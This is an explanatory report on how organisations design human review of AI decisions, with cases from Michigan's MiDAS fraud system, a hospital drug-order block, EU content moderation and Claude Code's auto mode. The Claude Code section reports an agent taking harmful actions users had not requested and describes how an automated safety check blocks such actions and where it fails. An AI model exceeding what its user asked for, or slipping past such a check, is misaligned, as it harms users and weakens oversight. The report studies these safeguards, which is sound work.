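# Human review of AI decisions: advisory and auto-acting systems, escalation, and the reviewer's work of checking

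## What it means for an AI system to advise, act or escalate

Banks, hospitals, welfare offices and employers use AI systems to judge individual cases, for example whether a payment is fraudulent, whether a mammogram shows a likely tumour, or whether an applicant qualifies for a benefit. An advisory system gives its verdict as a recommendation, and a member of staff makes the decision and carries it out. An auto-acting system's verdict takes effect without anyone approving it first. Some systems combine the two, acting alone on some cases and passing the others to a person, which is called escalation. A reviewer is the person who checks the AI's verdicts, before or after they take effect.

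### One payment, five designs

Suppose a bank's AI system checks a transfer to an account the customer has never paid before, ordered at night from an unfamiliar phone. The system classifies the transfer as fraud and estimates a 96% probability that this classification is correct. Under the bank's rules, the transfer goes out at the end of the hour unless a person or a system blocks it. One fraud analyst is on duty.

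A system that only advises shows its recommendation to block a transfer beside the transfer's details. If the analyst agrees, they open the payments program and enter the block by hand. If the analyst does nothing, the transfer goes through.

In an approval design, the system prepares the block and carries it out only if the analyst approves it with one click. Without the click there is no block, and again the money leaves. AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, often work this way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) note in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers build them to ask the user for approval as they go, so the same person is both customer and overseer.

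A veto design reverses the effect of not responding. The system announces that it will block the transfer in ten minutes, and the analyst can cancel the block within that time. The system makes the decision and carries it out, subject to the veto. If the analyst does nothing, the block takes effect, whether the analyst read the notice and agreed or was away from the desk.

The system can also act first and report afterwards. It blocks the transfer at once and adds a line to a log that the analyst reads later. The block stands unless the analyst lifts it, and by then the customer may have missed a deadline. If the system lets a fraudulent transfer through, the money may be gone before anyone opens the log.

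The remaining design acts on clear cases and escalates the rest. The bank sets an escalation threshold, and the system passes a case to a person when its probability of being right is below that threshold. The right threshold depends on what errors and reviews cost. If the bank sets it at 90%, the system blocks the night-time transfer on its own. A similar transfer with a verdict at 70% goes to the analyst, who decides whether to block it. To do so, the analyst either enters the block by hand or clicks on one the system has prepared. If the analyst never gets to it, the transfer goes out at the end of the hour, unless the bank holds escalated transfers until someone reviews them.

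That last condition matters in every design. If the bank held all suspicious transfers until an analyst reviewed them, an absent analyst would in effect block them, even if the system only advised. A designer therefore has to decide both what the system does without a person and what happens to the case if neither the system nor a person acts.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, classify human roles by what happens by default. A person is a gate if the process yields no decision without their contribution, and a switch if it yields decisions anyway but they can prevent, modify or override them. Someone who must approve a decision is a gate, even if they sign without reading, and someone who can veto it is a switch. A person's role depends on which process is being considered. In their example, a self-driving car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes, picks its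 own route unless the driver overrides it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene, although a person may have set the sensitivity of the brakes in advance. At the bank, an analyst who receives advice is a gate for blocks and a switch for payments, because payments go out by default.

Their treatment of timing is useful for systems that act first and report afterwards. Elapsed time matters only because it affects whether the reviewer can step in before a decision takes effect. A reviewer who checks a day's decisions in one batch before the bank releases them can still change each one. Someone who reads the log the next day can change how the system treats future transfers, but can at best repair what it has already done.

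Escalation assumes that the system can identify which cases are hard. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, lists this among the common false assumptions about automation in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). A system may register high uncertainty but continue anyway because nobody built a way to hand the case over. The EDPS says an automated welfare system, for instance, should alert an official when an applicant's income records conflict with the declared income. Cases that the system misjudges without registering any doubt are harder to catch, because a threshold on stated confidence won't flag them. The EDPS cites the symptom checker that Babylon Health supplied to a British general-practice service. In 2018, the health regulator raised concerns about its failure to detect serious conditions,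 including heart attacks.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers drew similar distinctions long before banks used machine learning. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how a human operator and a computer could divide the control of remote underwater vehicles, and a scale of ten levels of automation is still known by their names. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), a study of how far to automate the work of American controllers, gives the levels in full. The table paraphrases each level and lists the nearest of the five designs.

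| Level | What the computer does | Nearest design |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | None |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options | Advice only |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Advice only |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Advice only |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approval |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Acting and reporting |
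| 8 | Acts, and informs the person if asked | Acting, with a report on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person if it decides to | Acting, with no assured report |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | No human role |

Escalation has no row in the table because it puts different cases at different levels, with clear ones at 7 or above and doubtful ones at 4 or 5. The scale also makes the step from 5 to 6 look like any other. Baum and Laux object that the person's role changes in kind there, since at 5 the system acts only if the person approves, and at 6 it acts unless the person vetoes it in time. For anyone designing a review process, this is probably the most important division in the table.

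Endsley and Kiris (1995) had a shorter list of five modes, which MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises by who decides and who acts. Three of the modes correspond to advice, approval and veto, and the other two are no automation and full automation. In MITRE's summary of the approval mode, the system decides and acts while the human only concurs, whereas the usual view is that the approver makes the decision. The difference matters in practice. The EDPS argues that when people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process is in effect automated, even if a person makes the final decision. Its example is a tool that police in Durham, England, began using in 2017 to sort suspects by their risk of reoffending. Officers still made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but they often followed the score. Where staff rely heavily on recommendations,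 the EDPS says organisations should presume that the system is running by itself and oversee it accordingly. On that view, only observing reviewers can show whether they use the authority the design gives them.

A single level of automation is too coarse to describe most systems. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can have a high level of automation at one stage and a low level at another. The bank's advisory system almost fully automates the first two stages. It collects the phone's identity, the payee's history and the customer's past transfers, and calculates a probability from them. At the third stage it suggests an action, and the fourth is not automated, since the analyst enters the block by hand.

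"Advisory" thus describes only the last two stages, and the first two can considerably narrow an analyst's judgment. The National Research Council distinguishes software that highlights the relevant aircraft on a controller's screen and greys out the others from software that removes the others. An analyst cannot weigh a customer's earlier transfers to the same family if the screen omits them, even if the analyst is formally free to make the final decision.

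The Council notes that a controller can carry out a computer's recommendation by speaking the instruction to the pilot or by sending the computer's own text with a single keystroke. The keystroke version is very close to an approval design. A bank that adds a "block now" button to its advisory screen has changed its design in much the same way, perhaps without anyone noticing.

### Errors by the system and errors by the reviewer

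A fraud detection system can make two kinds of error. "Positive" means that the system reports finding what it was looking for, so a false positive is a legitimate payment that it flags as fraud. This can delay a customer's rent. A false negative is a fraudulent payment that the system classifies as legitimate, and somebody loses the money.

The 96% attached to the night-time transfer is informative only if the system is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often it is right. About 96 in every 100 of the verdicts it gives at 96% should then be correct. The bank can check this only over many cases with known outcomes. Calibration is also different from accuracy. A system that is right seven times in ten and states 70% for every payment is perfectly calibrated, but its probabilities don't help the bank pick out the payments that need a second look.

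Reviewers can show automation bias, which means relying on a machine's output, or on the absence of output, despite available evidence against it. An analyst shows this bias by blocking a transfer because the system flagged it as fraud, even though the file notes that the customer called to confirm the transfer. An analyst also shows it by letting money go to an account on the bank's own list of fraudsters because no alert appeared.

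Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate and the stakes warrant. An analyst who approves forty blocks without opening one file can therefore be complacent even if all forty are correct. In a 1997 review of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley class overreliance as misuse and link it to monitoring failures and biased decisions. They include workload and the machine's reliability among the factors that affect how well people monitor.

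Under-reliance is the opposite fault, giving correct machine output too little weight. For example, after several false alarms in a row, an analyst might start releasing transfers that the system has correctly flagged as fraud.

An inattentive analyst lets wrong blocks take effect in a veto design, but when the system only advises, the analyst fails to act on correct warnings and the fraud goes through.

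### Why "human in the loop" is not a design

Policies and product descriptions often promise "a human in the loop", but the phrase could describe several of these designs. Mitchell and colleagues trace it to three traditions. In aviation, the human has to prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, the human's responses train the model. Baum and Laux find the term used both for an annotator who labels the examples a learning system is least certain about and for a manager who could in theory override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. Orrie Dinstein and Jaymin Kim, writing for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, add that the phrase doesn't specify whether the human has the authority to overrule the tool or can only watch and report a failure.

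*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers finer terms, placing a person in the loop when approving each decision, on the loop when monitoring and intervening on exceptions, and over the loop when setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance. These terms help, but three are too few to distinguish five designs. Advice and approval both put the analyst in the loop, though they differ in who executes. "On the loop" suits the analyst with a veto. People could easily use it for the analyst who receives escalated transfers too, although those transfers are not blocked until that analyst decides. Under Baum and Laux's stricter definitions, this second analyst is a gate for the escalated transfers and at most a switch for the others, so no single label covers the job.

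These labels also don't describe what the reviewer can see. The University of Kent's *Is a Human in the Loop Enough?* describes a hypothetical system that reads students' requests for help, gives each a category and a priority, and drafts a reply. A member of staff then gets a summary and three options: approve, edit or refer. A diagram of the workflow would show this as a human decision even if the summary omitted something important from the student's message, or if dozens of other cases were waiting and approval was the quickest way through them. Anyone building or auditing such a process needs to know, for each kind of action, who decides, who executes, what happens if nobody responds, and what the reviewer can see and change.

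### A bank with 1,000 flagged payments a day

We can compare the designs in monetary terms using a hypothetical bank. Its AI system judges 1,000 flagged payments a day, which fall into three bands.

| Band | Payments a day | AI's verdict | Verdict is right | Errors are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 600 | Legitimate | 99% | False negatives |
| B | 250 | Legitimate | 70% | False negatives |
| C | 150 | Fraud | 96% | False positives |

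A wrong decision costs 100 euros and a review costs 5. The system is calibrated, so each percentage is both the probability it assigns to a verdict and the share of such verdicts that are correct. Using the same cost for both kinds of error is a simplification, since a real bank may lose far more on a large fraud than on a delayed transfer. The night-time transfer, which the system classified as fraud with 96% probability, belongs to band C.

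## Deciding whether the system advises or acts

If this bank let its system act on all 1,000 verdicts, the system would make 87 errors a day, 75 of them in band B, and these errors would cost 8,700 euros. Paying analysts to review every payment would cost 5,000 euros, so full review is worth the money only if they correct at least 50 of the 87 errors. This requires a catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer corrects) of about 57%. If the analysts also wrongly changed one in fifty of the 913 correct verdicts, they would add about 18 errors and would have to correct about 68 of the 87 to break even. Reviewing only the doubtful payments would be cheaper, but the analysts' corrections would still have to save at least as much as the review cost.

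The calculation also assumes that money can compensate for every error. Some errors do lasting harm or affect people who never learn of them, so a designer should ask other questions before relying on it.

### Six questions, in order

Reversibility and time come first because either can rule out a design however accurate the system is.

| Question | Answer that favours automatic action | Answer that favours advice or approval |
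|---|---|---|
| Can the action be undone? | Yes, quickly and fully | No, or only in part |
| How much time is there? | Less than a person needs to respond | Hours or days |
| Who is more accurate? | The system alone | A person who has seen the system's verdict |
| What does the person know that the system does not? | Nothing relevant | Facts missing from the record |
| Which error costs more? | Failing to act | Acting wrongly |
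| Can the affected person appeal? | Yes, before serious harm | No, or only on paper |

An action is reversible in practice only if someone can restore the earlier state before much harm follows. The bank can lift a block within the hour but often cannot recall money that has left. It might let the system block transfers on its own but want a person to approve the release of any transfer already on hold. The same distinction applies to coding agents, which are AI programs that write and run software. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the company's agent may edit files inside a project without a check, because version control keeps the earlier versions, but a command that deletes cloud storage must pass a check. Messages are also hard to take back. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health who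 lets the agent run largely unattended but does not let it send emails or chat messages on its own.

The time available determines whether a person can take part in a decision. Emergency braking happens too fast for anyone to review. With a few minutes, a system that acts unless someone vetoes the action can work, if a person is on duty to read the notice. With hours or days, the system can wait for approval with little disadvantage. A designer can sometimes gain time by having the system take a small, reversible step first. For example, holding a transfer for an hour does less damage than refusing it, and gives the analyst time to phone the customer.

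The bank should compare the accuracy of the system alone with that of analysts who have seen its verdicts, on the same payments. Analysts' accuracy without the verdicts is a separate matter, since they will have them when they work. The bank could run the system for a month without letting it act, have analysts decide with its verdicts on the screen, and later check both sets of decisions against the payments that proved fraudulent. If the analysts made more errors than the system, requiring their approval would make decisions slower and less accurate.

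Even an accurate system lacks facts that nobody has entered. An analyst who phones the customer can learn whether the customer ordered the transfer and weigh that against the system's verdict, which favours having the system advise. An analyst who sees the same fields as the system and applies the same rules adds a sign-off and a delay but no new information. The case for automatic action improves if the bank can put the missing fact into the record, for instance by letting customers announce large transfers in advance.

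Whether the system acts or waits when nobody responds should depend on the cost of each kind of error. If a missed fraud costs 2,000 euros and a needless block costs 20, the system should block first and let an analyst lift the block. If those costs are reversed, it should wait for approval. The costs often fall on different people, though. A bank that bears the fraud losses while its customers bear the delays will be tempted to count only its own losses.

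Appeal comes last because it repairs errors after they have done some harm. It supports automatic action only if affected people learn of the decision in time, understand it and can reach someone who can change it. The law may also forbid a fully automatic decision regardless of the other answers.

If the answers differ between two actions of the same system, each action needs its own design. When they differ from case to case, escalation is the natural choice.

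### Michigan's unemployment-fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let a computer system called MiDAS decide whether people who had drawn unemployment benefits had committed fraud. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, a lawsuit by five claimants against two of the agency's contractors, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The system followed fixed rules, which the agency called logic trees. Its simplicity makes little difference to the choice between advising and acting, because its decisions took effect without anyone's approval.

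MiDAS compared the wages that employers reported with what claimants had declared. If the two disagreed, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, the system made a finding of fraud by default. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant said the mistake was unintentional. A finding of fraud means that the claimant intended to deceive the agency, which the program had no way to establish. The penalty was two to four times the overpayment, and the state collected it from tax refunds and wages.

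The agency later reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) lists the official totals.

| How the agency reached the finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referral to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

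People also cite a figure of 93%, which comes from an earlier review that covered only some of the cases, as reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).

Findings with staff involvement thus failed about half as often. The staff may not account for the whole difference, because the agency did not assign cases to the two routes at random, and the cases it referred may have been stronger or weaker to begin with. Claimants could also still owe money after a reversal, since in most reversals they had received money they had no right to but had not intended fraud.

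The 44% is at least as informative as the 85%. Partway through the review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had taken an employer's wage total for a whole quarter and spread it evenly over the weeks. A claimant who worked in January, lost the job and drew benefits in March would appear to have worked all quarter. In an example from the court record, the agency's notice to Khadija Cole, one of the claimants who sued, put her wages at exactly $733.45 for every week from early April to late June 2014. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages would repeat the computer's error.

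Staff could also make findings with the same logic trees that MiDAS used, which required a finding of fraud whenever a claimant had not answered. Another claimant, Michelle Davison, has a file with employees' names beside every relevant step but one. The agency had still posted the questionnaire to an address where, by her account, she no longer lived, found against her when no answer came, and never sent it again after she gave a new address. She won a late appeal in 2017. By contrast, 15% of the reversals in the interim review came about because the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. A person can add that kind of knowledge, and after August 2015 the agency required trained staff to decide every fraud case and to contact the claimant or employer when they needed more information.

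A consultant had recommended something like an advisory system from the start, with MiDAS proposing decisions and an examiner reviewing them. But an examiner who disagreed would have had to send the case to a manager for approval, while one who agreed would have had nothing more to do. The same consultant urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud. Examiners working under those conditions probably would not have corrected many errors.

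Appeals did not make up for the missing review. They resolved 4,955 cases, whereas the later review reversed roughly 44,000 findings that no one had appealed. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline because the notice went to an old address or an online account they had stopped checking. The low number of appeals was therefore not evidence that the findings were right. The agency eventually began refunding more than $20.8 million, but by then some claimants had filed for bankruptcy. There was also no urgency that could have justified acting before a review. In one plaintiff's case, more than a year passed between the questionnaire and the finding.

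Michigan now uses AI in a more limited role in another benefit programme. According to Route Fifty's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026), the state's health department uses one AI tool to target food-aid cases likely to contain payment errors, and is introducing another that copies figures from scanned pay stubs and lets a person verify them.

### A hospital system's block on two drugs

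In 2006, two University of Pennsylvania hospitals began testing software that blocked certain orders from doctors. Warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, is much more likely to cause bleeding when taken with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Pharmacists already phoned clinicians who ordered both, but some clinicians went ahead anyway. Strom, Schinnar and their colleagues randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians, most of them resident physicians, either to that existing practice or to a new alert in the ordering software (Strom and Schinnar, 2011, *Evaluating Health Information Technology’s Clinical Effects*).

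The software blocked the order and displayed an alert that the combination was prohibited unless the patient urgently needed the antibiotic. Clinicians could bypass the block by phoning the pharmacy or by entering one accepted reason, which was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. They used that reason seven times during the trial. Like MiDAS, the software applied a fixed rule and acted on the result.

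The block changed what clinicians ordered. After 57% of the 194 alerts, the clinician did not order the drug again within ten minutes. In the comparison group, where 148 orders would have set off an alert, the figure was 13.5%. After adjusting for the type of clinician and for several orders by the same person, the estimated odds of reordering were 88% lower with the block. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, but the groups still differed at the end.

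The university's ethics board at first questioned whether it was right to withhold such a plainly useful alert from the comparison group. It approved the trial on condition of monthly monitoring, but ended it early because four patients in the alert group had treatment delayed or missed. One waited three days for the antibiotic. Clinicians failed to prescribe it as a preventive for another, who was critically ill. Two more went without warfarin, one for a day and the other for three. The researchers checked the records and found no infection or clot that the delays could have caused.

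The trial measured orders, so whether patients were better off overall is unknown. Strom and Schinnar note that someone would have to review the records of patients who received both drugs to find out how much bleeding the combination had caused. The alerts concerned only 52 patients, so four treatment problems is a sizeable number. The rule could not take account of a patient's urgent need, which a clinician might know about. Refusing an order withholds treatment from a patient who needs the drug, so it is not always a safe default. Delays lasted up to three days even though a call to the pharmacy could have released any of these orders, so a way to override a system protects people only if staff use it promptly.

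### Automatic removal on online platforms

Online platforms make far more automated decisions. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires them to explain each restriction they place on users' content and file the explanation in a public database. The European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* lists 3.8 billion decisions over six months, 43% of them fully automated. That is about 9 million automated decisions a day. Checking each one for thirty seconds would take about 9,500 people working eight-hour shifts, seven days a week.

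TikTok relies on automation more than most platforms. Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the second half of 2025, that automated systems handled 93.8% of violating content without human review, and that the company described 97.6% of the automated decisions as confirmed correct. *TikTok reports 189 million monthly users in the EU* (Drecksler, 2026) gives about 104 million removals for the first half of 2026, 94.1% of them automated. By then TikTok had 3,738 moderators for the EU, down from 6,354 in October 2024.

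Appeal results look much worse. In the DSA's first two years, users appealed 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed 30% of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the largest platforms' reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that they reversed their decisions in 39.1% of 45.3 million decided complaints. TikTok reversed 46.2%, YouTube 9.6% and the online retailer SHEIN 93.5%.

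TikTok's 97.6% and its 46.2% can both be true, because people appeal when they think the platform got it wrong, which makes appealed decisions a poor sample of all decisions. The reversals come to about 7.1 million. TikTok reported taking some 259 million moderation actions on its own initiative in the same half-year (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026, *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*), so the reversals equal a little under 3% of that total. This comparison is rough, since some complaints will concern other kinds of decisions or earlier ones. It also leaves out wrong removals that nobody appealed, and Michigan's experience suggests there can be many.

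A low reversal rate is also hard to interpret. YouTube may remove content more accurately than TikTok, or it may be less willing to admit mistakes. YouTube also considers many of the complaints it receives baseless, and it issued about 1.5 million suspensions for them in that half-year. Outside bodies reverse the platforms' decisions more often than the platforms do. In the first half of 2025, they overturned decisions in 52% of the cases they closed concerning Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. By Maynard's count, 85.5% of 7,770 decisions in the second half went against the largest platforms. Only about one dispute reached such a body for every 3,000 complaints that the platforms decided, so these were probably unusual cases. Courthouse News reports that one of the bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, also found many cases in which platforms had wrongly left hateful posts up.

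These data can't show whether people would have done better, because the published reversal counts don't separate automated decisions from human ones. The platforms' labels for which decisions were automated are also unreliable. Trujillo and colleagues found that Facebook and Instagram report extensive automation in their half-yearly summaries but mark no decisions in the database as fully automated. X marks nearly all of its decisions as manual and reports making them on the day the content appeared, which the researchers consider implausible. The European Commission was still discussing such inconsistencies with the platforms on December 2, 2026, according to its *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026).

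Removal meets several of the conditions for automatic action, because a platform can restore a post and harmful material spreads while waiting for a reviewer. But automatic removal relies heavily on users to find the errors, so they need an easy way to report them. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026) describes commitments that the Commission made binding on November 30. Meta has four months to simplify how users contest its decisions and report illegal content. Reaching the reporting tool had taken 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta has promised to cut this to two.

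### Permission prompts in Claude Code

The most direct comparison of approval with automatic action comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, it used to ask the user's permission before running a command or changing a file, which could mean dozens or hundreds of approvals a day. In auto mode, a separate AI model checks the actions that could do real damage, allows those it classifies as safe, and blocks the rest. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the default for new sessions on individual and team plans from August 14, 2026, and gave the company's evidence for the change.

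Users approve 97% of permission prompts for single commands. This alone is weak evidence of how carefully they check, because a careful user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless, and Anthropic accepts that most are probably routine. By contrast, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they seem to read plans. But plans leave more room for taste than commands do, so many of the rejected plans were probably just not what the user wanted.

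Many users had already removed much of the approval step themselves. By June 2026, about half of the people who ran Claude Code from the command line had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

For a controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. The testers refused it in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

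Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the tester approved, and the tester refused 6 that auto mode allowed. It follows that both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. If a tester had checked every command alongside auto mode, the two together would have stopped 943, only 6 more than auto mode alone, so the testers were of almost no use as a second check. They also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, probably because attention falls as prompts accumulate. Auto mode's rate stayed the same.

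There are good reasons to doubt that 13.6% is the catch rate of engineers at work. Anthropic was testing its own product, which auto mode makes more useful by letting the agent run longer without interruption. The testers were not risking their own code or customers. Each of them met only one planted command, so the study measures how people respond to a single rare danger and gives little evidence about people who meet danger more often and learn to expect it. The fall within sessions is harder to attribute to the artificial setting, because that setting was the same early and late in the session.

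Auto mode also did less well on real cases in an earlier test, where its check missed 17% of the 52 actions Anthropic had collected in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. The check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. In most of the misses that the company examined, the check identified the danger but treated something the user had said as consent. A user who asks the agent to clean up a proposed change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Only the user knows for certain what they meant, which is an argument for asking them.

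The company also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a database in live use, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. There was a gap at every severity level tested.

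This is weaker evidence than the experiment. The sessions were not a random sample, users chose their own mode, and a model assigned the grades. The choice of mode could explain part of the gap. Vorwerck interviewed an engineer at the software company Gusto who switches out of auto mode when working on production infrastructure and verifies each step by hand. If others do the same, manual sessions will contain more of the work that could cause serious harm, even if the reviewing is good.

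Auto mode can still return decisions to the user. When the check blocks an action, Claude usually tries a safer way or asks for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. A wrong block therefore does little harm, often requiring only a single retry. A user who has seen few prompts may read the next one more carefully, though the experiment did not test that.

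On October 22, Anthropic said auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the same kinds of plans. The published figures cover only Claude Code, where version control makes many mistakes easy to undo, and they may not apply to apps that work with other material.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the company still recommends that users review Claude's actions. People catch just 13.6% of dangerous commands, but the advice makes sense if they read more carefully when prompts are few and the stakes are obvious. The rejected plans give some reason to think they do. Commenting on the announcement in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) agrees that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous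 commands. Willison would prefer to run agents where they cannot reach data or tools that could do harm, which would make the choice of approver less important.

### When automatic action can replace approval

The value of an approval step depends on how often the system is wrong and how many of those errors the approver catches, so the seemingly conflicting results from Michigan and Claude Code are compatible. In Michigan, findings with staff involvement held up better than the computer's own. MiDAS was wrong in most of the cases it decided alone, so even investigators who largely followed its rules had plenty to correct. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check did far better than people. Auto mode was right about most of the planted commands, while the testers approved nearly all of them. A designer has to measure both the system's error rate and the share of errors the approver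 catches, because a click on "approve" doesn't show either one.

A high catch rate is not enough to justify automatic action either. The drug alert stopped many more orders than the pharmacists' phone calls did, but the ethics board ended the trial because of what happened to patients whose treatment the alert delayed. The harm from a wrong action also depends a good deal on how long it stands. Claude can retry a blocked command at once, but a removed post stays down until a complaint succeeds, and some people in Michigan waited years for errors to be corrected.

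On this evidence, replacing approval with automatic action is reasonable when approvers have been shown to catch few errors and someone will quickly notice and reverse a wrong action. It is hard to defend when correcting an error depends on someone who may never learn of the decision. The evidence is limited because none of the four cases compares both designs on the same real decisions and counts the resulting harm. An organisation considering removing its approvers could first make that comparison on a sample of its own cases.

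## Deciding which cases go to a person

The hypothetical bank can do much better than full automation or full review if it reviews only the payments for which a review saves more than it costs. To find those payments, it needs to know how likely the AI's verdict is to be right, how accurate its reviewers are, and what a review costs compared with an error.

### The escalation threshold

Suppose for now that reviewers never make a mistake. Let p be the AI's probability of being right, E the cost of an error and R the cost of a review. If the system acts on its verdict, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × E. If it escalates the case, the only cost is R. Escalation is cheaper when R is less than (1 − p) × E, which rearranges to

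p < 1 − R/E.

At the bank's costs, the threshold is 1 − 5/100, or 95%.

| Band | AI's verdict is right | Expected cost if the system acts | Cost of a perfect review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 1 euro | 5 euros | Act |
| B | 70% | 30 euros | 5 euros | Escalate |
| C | 96% | 4 euros | 5 euros | Act |

Only band B goes to the analysts. Its 250 reviews cost 1,250 euros, and the 12 errors that remain in bands A and C cost 1,200. The total of 2,450 euros is less than half the cost of reviewing everything.

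The threshold depends on the cost of a review relative to the cost of a mistake, so it should rise as mistakes become more expensive. For the night-time transfer, with its 96% verdict, a 5-euro review is worth paying for if a mistake would cost more than 125 euros. The two kinds of error may need separate thresholds. If a missed fraud costs 2,000 euros and a needless block costs 20, the threshold is 99.75% for verdicts of "legitimate" and 75% for verdicts of "fraud". The bank would then review bands A and B and let the system block band C by itself.

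Real reviewers make mistakes. Let q be their accuracy on the escalated cases. Escalating now costs R + (1 − q) × E, and this is less than (1 − p) × E only when

q − p > R/E.

A review is worth its cost only if the reviewer's accuracy exceeds the AI's by more than the cost ratio, which for the bank is five percentage points. In band B, the reviewer must therefore be more than 75% accurate. In band C, the threshold would be 101%, so no reviewer could be accurate enough to justify the cost.

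| Design | Reviews a day | Errors a day | Daily cost in euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full automation | 0 | 87 | 8,700 |
| Perfect review of everything | 1,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| Perfect review of band B | 250 | 12 | 2,450 |
| Review of band B, 85% accurate | 250 | 49.5 | 6,200 |
| Review of band B, 75% accurate | 250 | 74.5 | 8,700 |

Having reviewers who are 85% accurate rather than perfect costs the bank 3,750 euros a day, three times what it spends on the reviews. Small errors in placing the threshold cost far less.

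The break-even accuracy of 75% is not demanding. The AI is already right about 175 of the 250 payments in band B, so reviewers reach 75% by correcting one in six of its 75 errors, as long as they overturn no correct verdicts. If they also overturn one in twenty of the correct verdicts, they have to correct 28% of the errors.

Payments that are hard for the system may also be hard for analysts, so the bank should measure the analysts' accuracy on escalated cases. A test on ordinary payments would probably overstate that accuracy.

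### Language models that choose their own threshold

The rule works only if the system's probabilities are calibrated and something compares them with the bank's threshold. An AI agent built on a language model may have no explicit threshold, but each time it runs a command without asking, it has in effect decided not to escalate. In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) measured the implicit escalation thresholds of eight language models.

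They also prove that 1 − R/E is the only threshold that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated, and that if the system's probabilities are too high by a fixed amount, the effective threshold drops by the same amount. At the bank, a system whose probabilities are ten points too high would act on any verdict with a true probability above 85%. It would let a payment at 86% go through at an expected cost of 14 euros, when a review would cost 5.

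The main tasks were to predict whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. Each model made a prediction and then chose whether to implement it or escalate. Most cases came with a note on how often a simple statistical rule was right in similar cases, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. By varying the accuracy in the note, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time, which they call its implicit threshold.

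The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to above 100% for two models. For those two, the fitted line stayed above one half even when a prediction was certain to be right. GPT-5-nano, a smaller model in the same family as GPT-5-mini, had a threshold of 91%. Neither size nor family predicted the result. No threshold was wrong in itself, because the models did not yet have information on what errors and reviews cost. But an organisation that replaced one model with another could change how many cases reach its staff without changing any rule.

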